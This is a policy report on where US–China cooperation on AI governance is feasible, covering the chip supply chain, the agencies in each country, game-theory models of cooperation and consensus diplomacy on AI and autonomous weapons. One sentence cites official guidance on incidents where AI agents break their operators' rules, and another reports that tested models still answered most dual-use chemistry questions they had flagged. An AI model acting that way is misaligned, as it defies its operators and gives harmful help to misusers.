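# Where US–China Cooperation on AI Governance Is Feasible and Where It Becomes Zero-Sum

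## Background: what advanced AI depends on and who governs it in the two countries

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments hold talks about its dangers and have endorsed some of the same international texts. They also compete for the lead, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips required for the most capable systems. Whether the two can agree on a given AI question depends partly on who makes those chips and partly on which officials in each government have the authority to make an agreement.

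Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models learn from very large amounts of text, images and code, and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. US officials also use a narrower term, "covered frontier models". In the June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models qualify, based on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities such as hacking.

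Compute is the processing power used to train and run such models. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. It can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Running the finished model takes far less compute per question, but the total adds up over millions of users. AI also depends on data and skilled researchers, but chips are the easiest of these for a government to count and stop at a border. They are physical objects that must be manufactured and shipped, while data is easy to copy and researchers publish their work and change jobs.

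### From chip design to data centre

Design is the first step in making a chip, and the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) are all American. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, a frontier chip needs a logic die that does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply it with data, and an advanced package that joins the two.

Most of the physical work of making AI chips happens outside the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the logic dies. Enki AI's *Top 10 AI Chip and Memory Companies Winning the Data Center Supply Race in 2026* puts its share of the most advanced AI processors at over 90%, and Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) gives 92% for leading-edge chips in general. Both are market digests rather than first-hand counts, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but they agree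 that TSMC has no close rival. To make circuits that fine, TSMC needs lithography machines that print patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells them. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that the printing requires.

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the logic die so that the processor doesn't have to wait for data. Chen and Li report in *Why TSMC's CoWoS bottleneck could lock AI memory makers into Nvidia's orbit* that the makers competing to supply the newest generation are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The two Korean firms have nearly nine tenths of the market, according to Closelooknet's figures. Memory makers also depend on the Dutch machines. Garg (2026) reports in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* that SK Hynix plans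 to buy about $8 billion of ASML's EUV equipment by the end of 2027. TSMC packages the logic and memory together in Taiwan, using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

Some of these links limit output more than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The other dies went into products such as phones and ordinary computers, so foundries could have devoted more of their logic output to AI if there had been enough memory and packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the limit. During such a shortage, more chips for one customer tend to mean fewer or later chips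 for another.

The finished chips go into data centres, and a data centre's user may not be its owner. Remote access, which usually means renting chips over a network, lets a company in one country train a model on machines in another. Chinese companies have used data centres this way in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, The Korea Times reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). A US rule of November 2026 restricts the practice.

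China dominates none of the links described here, though it does make its own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. The United States dominates chip design and has a share of memory production. Washington can block Nvidia's exports under its own law, but to block exports of Dutch machines or Korean memory stacks, it needs either the cooperation of the Dutch or South Korean government or a legal means of reaching foreign firms. The White House acknowledged this limit in its AI plan of July 2025. MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology, quotes the plan's aim of keeping allies from supplying adversaries with the technologies that Washington is trying to control.

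### Who decides in Washington and Beijing

In Washington, the president sets AI policy, mostly by executive order, and the White House coordinates the departments. Since October 2026, part of that coordination has been handled by a Super Intelligence Force of four officials, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Gulf News article *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The name follows from an earlier order in which Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch's official vocabulary.

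The US Treasury handles a good part of the government's dealings with China on AI. According to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview from the Brookings Institution, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his team were responsible for preparing Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Officials signalled beforehand that the two presidents would discuss AI threats from non-state actors, meaning terrorists and criminals. In the June order, Trump also gave the Treasury the lead in forming a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

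The Commerce Department has legal authority over chip exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides which chips need a licence for which destinations and grants or refuses the licences. Commerce does not always write the rules it issues, however. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule.

Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and writes voluntary guidance for their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and since the autumn of 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A November Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth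 of its British counterpart's. According to the report, the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

The US federal government also cannot block a model's release. Trump wrote into the June order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House finished the framework for these voluntary tests in August but had not made it public as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

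In China, the Foreign Ministry conducts the diplomacy and puts forward the country's positions on global AI governance. The Cyberspace Administration of China decides what may reach the Chinese public and supervises the licensing assessments for chatbots (Werbach 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). Chinese law also requires an algorithm registry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes policy for the electronics, telecommunications and software industries. Fudan University in Shanghai credits it with guiding the drafting of an international action plan on AI. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts technical standards, including those on the security of generative AI services.

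The two countries' offices differ in their powers and in how they divide the work. A Chinese regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, a power CAISI lacks in the United States. In Washington, one department both licenses chip exports and tests models, while another has done much of the preparation for talks with Beijing.

### What each government says it wants

The US government openly aims to stay ahead in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is headed "Winning the Race" and opens with a statement in which Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That December, in the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI and described a race with adversaries for supremacy.

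As part of its AI strategy, the United States wants other countries to adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models, a goal set in the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). According to Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, Biden's officials treated AI as a race with no finish line that the United States could lead, which left room for work on shared dangers. Trump's officials now treat it as a race with a winner, and some of them accept Chinese customers using American hardware if that keeps the hardware dominant. Others in the administration want to deny China that hardware. *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China*, published by BusinessGhana the day after the plan came out, points to this tension. In a single sentence, the plan's drafters hoped both to build a global alliance on American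 technology and to stop adversaries "free-riding" on it.

China's declared aims are development, access and a larger role for the United Nations. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July 2025, calls AI an "international public good" and asks for global solidarity in dealing with its risks. *China launches global AI governance action plan at Shanghai conference* (The Edition) reports that China wants the UN to be the central platform for digital governance. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and other departments issued a second plan. Its measures include better access to computing power, more high-quality data and the promotion of open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

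The US and Chinese governments disagree over whether bodies like the UN should set and oversee AI rules at all, and over the values those rules should reflect, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories.

The Chinese texts are worded differently from the American ones, but China also seeks an advantage in AI. Xi Jinping has told his country to "take the lead and win advantages" in the field, as quoted by Werbach. A government that cannot freely buy the best chips also has an obvious interest in a norm that computing power should be widely available. The difference in wording still matters because both countries can develop and be safer from accidents, but they cannot both be dominant.

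### A test and a shipment

In diplomacy, a meeting adopts a text by consensus when no participant formally objects. This is weaker than unanimous support, because a state can let through wording it does not much like. Some meetings do not require even consensus, and their texts commit only the states that choose to sign.

A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, measure or manage something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Official guidance that isn't a formal standard is often voluntary too. For example, in 2026 CAISI and two US security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

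Safety testing, or evaluation, measures a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of the safeguards around them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, working with CAISSI, recently wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. On safeguards, the test found that the models still answered most of the questions they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use.

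An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The exporting government can impose it without the agreement of the buyer's government. The United States uses export controls to ban sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and so keep an advantage, as ETV Bharat reports in *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI Technology* (2026).

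If American and Chinese testers adopted a common test of how much a model helps a novice with a chemical weapon, the Americans could still use the questions after the Chinese had run them. Common safety standards would also benefit both countries, as Hass and Chan discuss, because malicious users could no longer choose whichever side's model has weaker guardrails. But models overfit to tests that circulate widely, as a Scale AI executive told FedScoop, so both sides would have to keep the questions out of their training data.

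If Nvidia sells ten thousand of its best chips to a Chinese AI company, Nvidia earns revenue and the buyer can train a stronger model. But American companies cannot use those chips once they are running in China, and when memory is scarce, factories cannot quickly make replacements. If the US government measures success by its lead over China, it will count the stronger Chinese model as a loss even if nobody misuses it.

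## What makes an issue cooperative or zero-sum

Game theory can describe how the payoffs to the US and Chinese governments differ between a shared safety test and a shipment of chips. A game is a table showing what each side gets from every combination of choices. Each pair of numbers lists the American payoff first. Larger numbers represent outcomes a government prefers. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these payoffs.

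### Choosing a common standard

Suppose American and Chinese testers use different formats to report how an AI model performed. Both would benefit from a single format, but each government would rather the other switched.

| | China uses the US format | China uses the Chinese format |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses the US format** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US uses the Chinese format** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

*How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (Farrell, 2024) describes this as a mixed-motive coordination game, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different options. Either shared format is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by switching alone. For example, if both use the US format, China's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it left. The agreement therefore needs little policing once it is in place.

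The hard part is choosing the format. Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examines disputes of this kind over broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. It argues that states mostly disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither side can do better unless the other does worse. Both shared formats lie on that frontier. Krasner explains the outcomes by the states' interests and relative power. States set up common regimes for the spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the division alone, but formed none for broadcasting or remote sensing, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles.

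A country can have more bargaining power if it would do better without a deal. Suppose the United States would get 1 rather than 0 if talks failed and it kept its own format, because most developers already use it. It would then gain only 1 by switching to the Chinese format, while China would still gain 2 by switching to the American one. China would therefore lose more if talks failed, which gives it more reason to concede.

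### Agreements that tempt each side to cheat

A shared reporting format is easy to keep using, but developers lose time and sales when they hold back a powerful model until it passes a safety test. In a hypothetical case, both governments promise to make their developers wait, and we count the results as losses.

| | China keeps the promise | China breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the promise** | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
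| **US breaks it** | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

Suppose the United States and China each promise to test new AI models before deploying them. If both keep the promise, each loses 1 from waiting. If only one keeps it, that side loses 10 because its rival gets ahead, and the rival loses nothing. If both break it, each loses 5 to accidents with untested models. The United States does better by breaking the promise whatever China does, since it loses 0 instead of 1 if China keeps the promise and 5 instead of 10 if China breaks it. China faces the same choice, so both break the promise and lose 5, even though each would have lost only 1 if both had kept it.

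This is the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers come from the essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), which also repeats the game three times. Each player then loses 15 if both always cheat and 3 if both always cooperate. Repeating the game three times doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, though. If both sides know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before.

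Repetition helps cooperation when there is no known last round. Suppose each side would answer a broken promise by never keeping its own again, and let d be the weight a government gives the next round compared with the present one. A government that keeps its promise loses 1 in every round, while one that breaks it loses nothing now and 5 in every later round. Keeping the promise is at least as good when d is 0.2 or more, so even a fairly impatient government would comply. But if cheating stays hidden for ten rounds, the cheater gets ten rounds without loss before the punishment starts, and d has to be at least 0.85.

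Political scientists use the term "shadow of the future" for the effect that expected later dealings have on present choices. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites, which each side can leave alone because it expects retaliation if it interferes with the other's. He also argues that a long shadow makes an agreement easier to enforce but may lead each side to hold out for better terms, because governments will have to live with them for longer.

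Fearon concludes that almost every attempt at international cooperation starts as a bargaining problem and then, in most cases, becomes an enforcement problem. A safety test could easily go through both stages. The governments would first have to agree on its format and questions. If they also promised to hold back models that failed, each would have to trust the other to keep that promise or check that it did.

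### Cooperation that depends on trust

Cooperation can fail even when neither side would want to cheat a partner who cooperates. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) illustrates this with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap the stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a meal he likes less and the others get nothing.

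Suppose both governments would most like to keep AI agents away from their offensive cyber weapons, provided that the other does the same. With Jervis's ranking of the outcomes, the table looks like this:

| | China holds back | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US does not** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability Washington assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 1 + 3p to the United States and not holding back is worth 2 + p, so Washington should hold back if p is above one half. If being the only one to hold back were worth, say, −5 instead of 1, p would have to be above seven eighths. The two governments could therefore fail to reach an outcome they both want, even if each knows the other wants it.

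Jervis considers fear of exploitation the strongest cause of such failures. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. He argues that cooperation is most likely when a state would lose little by being cheated once but a great deal if cooperation collapsed.

Officials can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, but it never mentions the possibility that neither would.

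### Dividing a fixed stock

Now suppose that a factory has 10,000 chips and the two countries have to divide them.

| US share | China's share | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* treats every good worth fighting over like a dollar divided between two people, where any change in the split gives one side what the other loses. One of its examples is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it had, and India got less than it wanted. On this view, any goodwill that followed was an added benefit and did not change the division.

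That description fits the border line, but it covers only part of the decision to settle. If a quarrel over the 10,000 chips would leave 4,000 of them unused and each country with 3,000, both countries would do better with any division that gave each more than 3,000. They would still have opposed interests over the exact split.

### When one side's security threatens the other

States that want nothing from each other can still have opposed interests, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. For example, Britain once needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended.

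How severe the security dilemma is depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is easier, a state can offset its rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the arms race dies down. If attack is easier, waiting is dangerous, and even a state content with what it has may strike first. If states can tell the weapons apart, they can protect themselves without alarming their neighbours.

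Repairing a software flaw protects the software's owner without threatening anyone. But an AI model that finds such flaws can help either a defender or an attacker, and a rival government that knows only that the model exists cannot tell which use its owner intends.

Jervis thought the problem was almost impossible to solve if leaders believe their own security requires the other side to be insecure. The American aim of unchallenged dominance in AI is close to that belief, at least if officials mean it literally.

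### Relative gains

When safety depends on how two countries compare, a government may turn down a profitable deal because its rival would profit more. Joseph Grieco defended this as a general feature of international politics in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He belonged to the realist school, which emphasises that states have no authority above them to enforce their agreements. In a passage quoted by Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, Grieco wrote that a state's fundamental goal is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". He expressed the value of a deal, U, with a formula:

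U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a deal is worth V − k(W − V) to a state, where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies. If the United States gains 2 and China gains 6, the gap is 4 and the deal is worth 2 − 4k to Washington, which accepts only if k is below 0.5. If both gain the same amount, there is no gap and Washington accepts at any k.

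| k | Value to the US if it gains 2 and China gains 6 | Value to the US if each gains 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |

Both deals produce a total gain of 8, so China could save the unequal one by giving the United States 2 of its 6. If it can't transfer part of that gain directly, it might make a concession on another issue, a practice known as linkage.

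Lieshout points out that the formula is milder than Grieco's own verbal rule, under which a state refuses whenever its partner gains more. In his example, one state gains 25, the other gains 60 and k is 0.7. The deal is still worth 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5 to the first state, so that state should accept it.

His more important objection is that Grieco left out what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains more from it. The same reasoning applies when the stakes are lower. If the United States and China would each lose 3 by failing to agree, then refusing is worth −3 to Washington. It should accept the unequal deal as long as 2 − 4k is greater than −3, which raises the limit on k from 0.5 to 1.25.

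At the other extreme, a state might care only about the gap. Grieco's formula can be rewritten as (1 + k)V − kW. When k is 1, the rival's gain counts half as much as the state's own, and when k is 9, it counts nine tenths as much. As k grows without limit, the two weights become equal and only the difference V − W matters. If both governments think this way, Washington wants to maximize V − W and Beijing wants to maximize W − V, and those two quantities always add up to zero.

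Even the choice of reporting format then becomes zero-sum. The American format would be worth +1 to Washington and −1 to Beijing, while separate formats would be worth 0 to both. Beijing would therefore refuse to share the American format, even though it would gain 2 in absolute terms. A deal that benefited both governments equally would be worth nothing to either, however large the gains.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but finds that it matters much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Applying Grieco's formula to the tables above partly supports this. In the reporting game, China would accept the American format at any k below 2, because the gap between the two countries' gains is small compared with China's own gain. In the prisoner's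 dilemma over untested models, a k of 0.5 raises the weight that a government must give to the next round from 0.2 to 0.6. The stag hunt is more fragile than Snidal's claim suggests. Once k is above 0.5, a government does better by taking advantage of a partner who holds back than by holding back too, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Snidal also finds that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose a deal gives one country 2 and its partner 3, while a third country gets nothing. The first country falls behind its partner by 1 but moves ahead of the third by 2. This finding applies only modestly to the frontier of AI, where the United States and China mainly compare themselves with each other. It is more relevant to testing standards, because other countries may agree on them without a country that stays out.

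Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questions whether states simply prefer relative gains. In his model, their concern for relative gains depends on the constraints they face. The same two governments could therefore have a low k (concern for relative gains) on one issue and a high k on another, depending on whether the rival could use its gain to threaten the other.

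In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He considered Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons for states to care about the gap in gains. Powell's approach is still the more useful one for AI policy, because officials can investigate what a rival would be able to do with its gain.

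### Scarcity and rivalry over position

People who call AI chips zero-sum often merge two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first concerns scarcity, as a company cannot use a chip while another company is using it. The second concerns position, as the United States and China cannot each be ahead of the other in AI.

| | The rival's gain does not threaten one's position | The rival's gain threatens one's position |
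|---|---|---|
| **Both can use it at once** | Test questions about chemical weapons | A published method for training better models |
| **Only one can use it at a time** | Chips for analysing hospital scans | Chips for training frontier models |

Scarcity alone does not make trade zero-sum. Suppose a Chinese company values a batch of Nvidia chips at $160 million, and Nvidia could sell it elsewhere for $100 million. At a price of $130 million, each company gains $30 million. If a shortage led an American company to offer $150 million, the Chinese company would have to pay more than that, and the total gain from selling to it rather than to the American company would fall to $10 million. If the American company offered $170 million, it would get the chips. As with houses or oil, scarcity affects the price and determines who misses out, but the seller still gains from the sale.

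The sum changes when the US government counts the effect on security. If Nvidia's alternative is worth $100 million, as before, and Washington puts the cost of a stronger Chinese model at $20 million, the United States is still $10 million ahead at a price of $130 million. If the security cost is $50 million, the United States loses at that price, but both countries would gain a little at $155 million. If the cost is above $60 million, it exceeds the total gain from the trade, and no price leaves both countries better off.

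The sale becomes a conflict if every price the Chinese buyer would accept leaves the United States worse off, even if the payoffs don't add up to exactly zero. Nvidia itself doesn't bear the harm to national security, so it may want to make a sale that the US government wants to stop.

Much of the argument over chip sales is about how much they harm the seller's national security, which no market puts a price on. An official who thinks the buyer could easily get similar chips elsewhere will consider the harm small, while one who thinks a few months' lead could decide a conflict will consider it very large, perhaps larger than any commercial gain. Fearon raises a similar problem in criticizing scholars who match each international issue to a simple two-by-two game like those above. He argues that most of the analysis consists of deciding what the players' preferences are, and that these scholars'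 theory gives no guidance on how to do it.

A contest for the lead can also make both sides worse off, as in models of an AI race where each side cuts back on safety to get ahead. Both countries can therefore gain from making the contest less dangerous, even though only one can lead.

### Five questions for an AI issue

The tables and formulas suggest five questions for judging whether cooperation on an issue is likely.

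1. Can both sides use the thing at once? If they can't, they have to divide a stock, and more for one means less for the other.
2. Does the rival's gain lower or raise one's own risk? If it lowers the risk, a government has reason to want its rival to do well. If it raises the risk, the government will care more about the gap.
3. What does cooperating reveal? An exchange may teach a rival more than was intended, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, count the exposure of sensitive information among the risks of joint safety research.
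4. Can cheating be seen in time? The longer it stays hidden, the more a cheater gains before its partner responds.
5. What does failure to agree cost? A government that would be badly off without a deal will accept a less equal one.

The answers to the questions are very different for the test for chemical-weapons help and the shipment of ten thousand advanced chips. The answers for the shipment are from Washington's point of view.

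| Question | Shared chemical-weapons test | Shipment of advanced chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| Can both use it at once? | Yes, if the questions stay out of training data | No |
| What does the rival's gain do to one's own risk? | Lowers it, because terrorists have fewer weak models to choose from | Raises it, if the chips train models with military or hacking uses |
| What does cooperating reveal? | The questions, and possibly what the testers know about weapons | The hardware itself, which the buyer can study |
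| Can cheating be seen in time? | Partly, by testing models on new questions | With difficulty, because the same chips can run civilian or military work |
| What does failure to agree cost? | Both countries remain exposed to the weaker safeguards | Lost sales for the US, but a larger lead if China has no good substitute |

Of the five answers, the second often matters most, because it determines whether a government wants its rival to succeed. On the chemical test, each country is safer if the other's models refuse to help a poisoner. That leaves the practical difficulties of protecting the questions and deciding how much to disclose. If one country secretly trains its models on the questions, its results become misleading, but the other can still test its own models.

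Washington and Beijing have opposing interests in a shipment of chips to a civilian buyer in China. Better monitoring could help if Washington's main worry were that the buyer would pass the chips to the army. It would not address a worry that Chinese companies will build better models in general, since the buyer could keep every promise and still narrow the American lead. Beijing also has more to lose from a refusal than Washington does, so Washington has little reason to compromise unless Beijing offers something on another issue.

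The answers can change with the details. A joint test of hacking ability would be harder to agree on than the chemical one, because good test questions might also help a rival train a better hacking model. A shipment of older chips for hospital scans would be easier to approve than a shipment of the latest chips, provided the buyer couldn't combine enough of the older ones to train a frontier model.

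## How consensus forums bring China and Western states to agreement

Diplomats can also change the details of an issue by deleting whatever one side dislikes from a text until nobody objects. China and Western governments have reached many of their joint positions on AI this way, at summits, in the UN General Assembly and in arms-control talks in Geneva. The resulting texts contain much agreed language about risk but require governments to do almost nothing.

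The forums have different rules for reaching agreement. At a summit, the host government usually drafts a declaration, consults the other delegations and invites them to endorse it, so a state that dislikes the text can stay out without stopping the rest. The General Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote, but any member can request a vote, and then the majority decides. Either way, its resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, has the strictest rule. Its 128 parties decide everything by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision.

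### From agenda to adopted text

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have spent more than ten years discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which use sensor data to select and attack targets without human input. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating rules on these weapons.

States must agree on an agenda before they can discuss anything on it. On the first morning of UN talks on killer robots, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and civil society groups join the debate. That blocked the agenda and halted the conference before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. A state can delay a proposal this way without arguing against it.

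The next step is a draft, which a chair often prepares. In this case the work had begun three years earlier, when the parties told an expert group to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). Leaving the nature open allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that didn't to work on the same document. The Dutch chair presented a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The expert group adopted its final report by consensus that same month, its chair told the United Nations committee preparing the conference.

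Delegates put square brackets around words they have not agreed on, often with alternatives beside them. A clear majority started the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol, but by Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in brackets. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes over the next two nights.

| When | Wording under discussion |
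|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing humanitarian law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
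| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty made most of these concessions so that Russia and the United States would agree to the text. Even after the text no longer promised a treaty, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the other delegations dropped them.

The text the parties finally adopted gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published shortly before the conference, Human Rights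 Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress.

Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible. Løvold, writing in the newsletter of a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, diplomats told the newspaper that the American delegates had looked for a compromise, unlike the Russians. In both accounts, the United States was reluctant to commit to a binding protocol.

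The Guardian reported, according to Antena 3, that China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. But in October, China had abstained when the General Assembly voted 163 to 5 for negotiations, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. A French researcher quoted in The Straits Times describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". While Russia was blocking a protocol, China could sound open to one without having to decide whether to accept it.

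### Why rivals can sign these texts

Suppose we rate texts from 0, for a statement with no content, to 10, for a strict and enforceable treaty. If 127 states would accept anything up to 8 and one would accept nothing above 2, a consensus forum can produce at most a 2. A vote could produce an 8, but the holdout would probably ignore it or refuse to join. At a summit, the other 127 could sign an 8 without the holdout. Cooperation between the United States and China is limited to the lower of their two numbers, no matter how many other countries would accept more.

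Governments can't be outvoted in a forum that decides by consensus, so they can join the talks without risking a result they would have to disown. They can also accept goals that they would reject as binding obligations. The declaration from the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026 included no concrete commitments but highlighted voluntary initiatives, including one to pool research capabilities, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

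Broad wording makes agreement easier still. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In the opening paragraph of the 2026 text, states recognised that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". An army planning to buy more AI and a campaigner who wants limits on it could both accept that wording.

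Relative gains hardly matter for a text like this. If both governments get the same small diplomatic benefit from signing, there is no gap for Grieco's k to multiply. Relative gains would matter more for a clause that limited the size of training runs, because it might set the leader back more than the follower, or keep the follower in second place.

### Who signed and who refused

The United States, China and Britain have each endorsed only some of the main texts. For the UN resolutions and the CCW mandate, the table shows whether a country let the text pass, which is a weaker form of support than signing it.

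| Text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Led it | Co-sponsored it | Let it pass |
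| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Supported it | Led it | Let it pass |
| UN resolution creating a scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Let it pass | Let it pass | Let it pass |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Endorsed | Refused | Endorsed |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Refused | Refused | Endorsed |
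| CCW mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Let it pass | Let it pass | Let it pass |

At Bletchley Park in England, governments acknowledged that AI could threaten human rights, privacy and fairness, and that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm. China then stayed out of the governments' statement at Seoul. However, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, joined the safety pledges that companies made there. This is evidence that a Chinese company was willing to make such promises, but it doesn't explain why Beijing stayed out of the statement.

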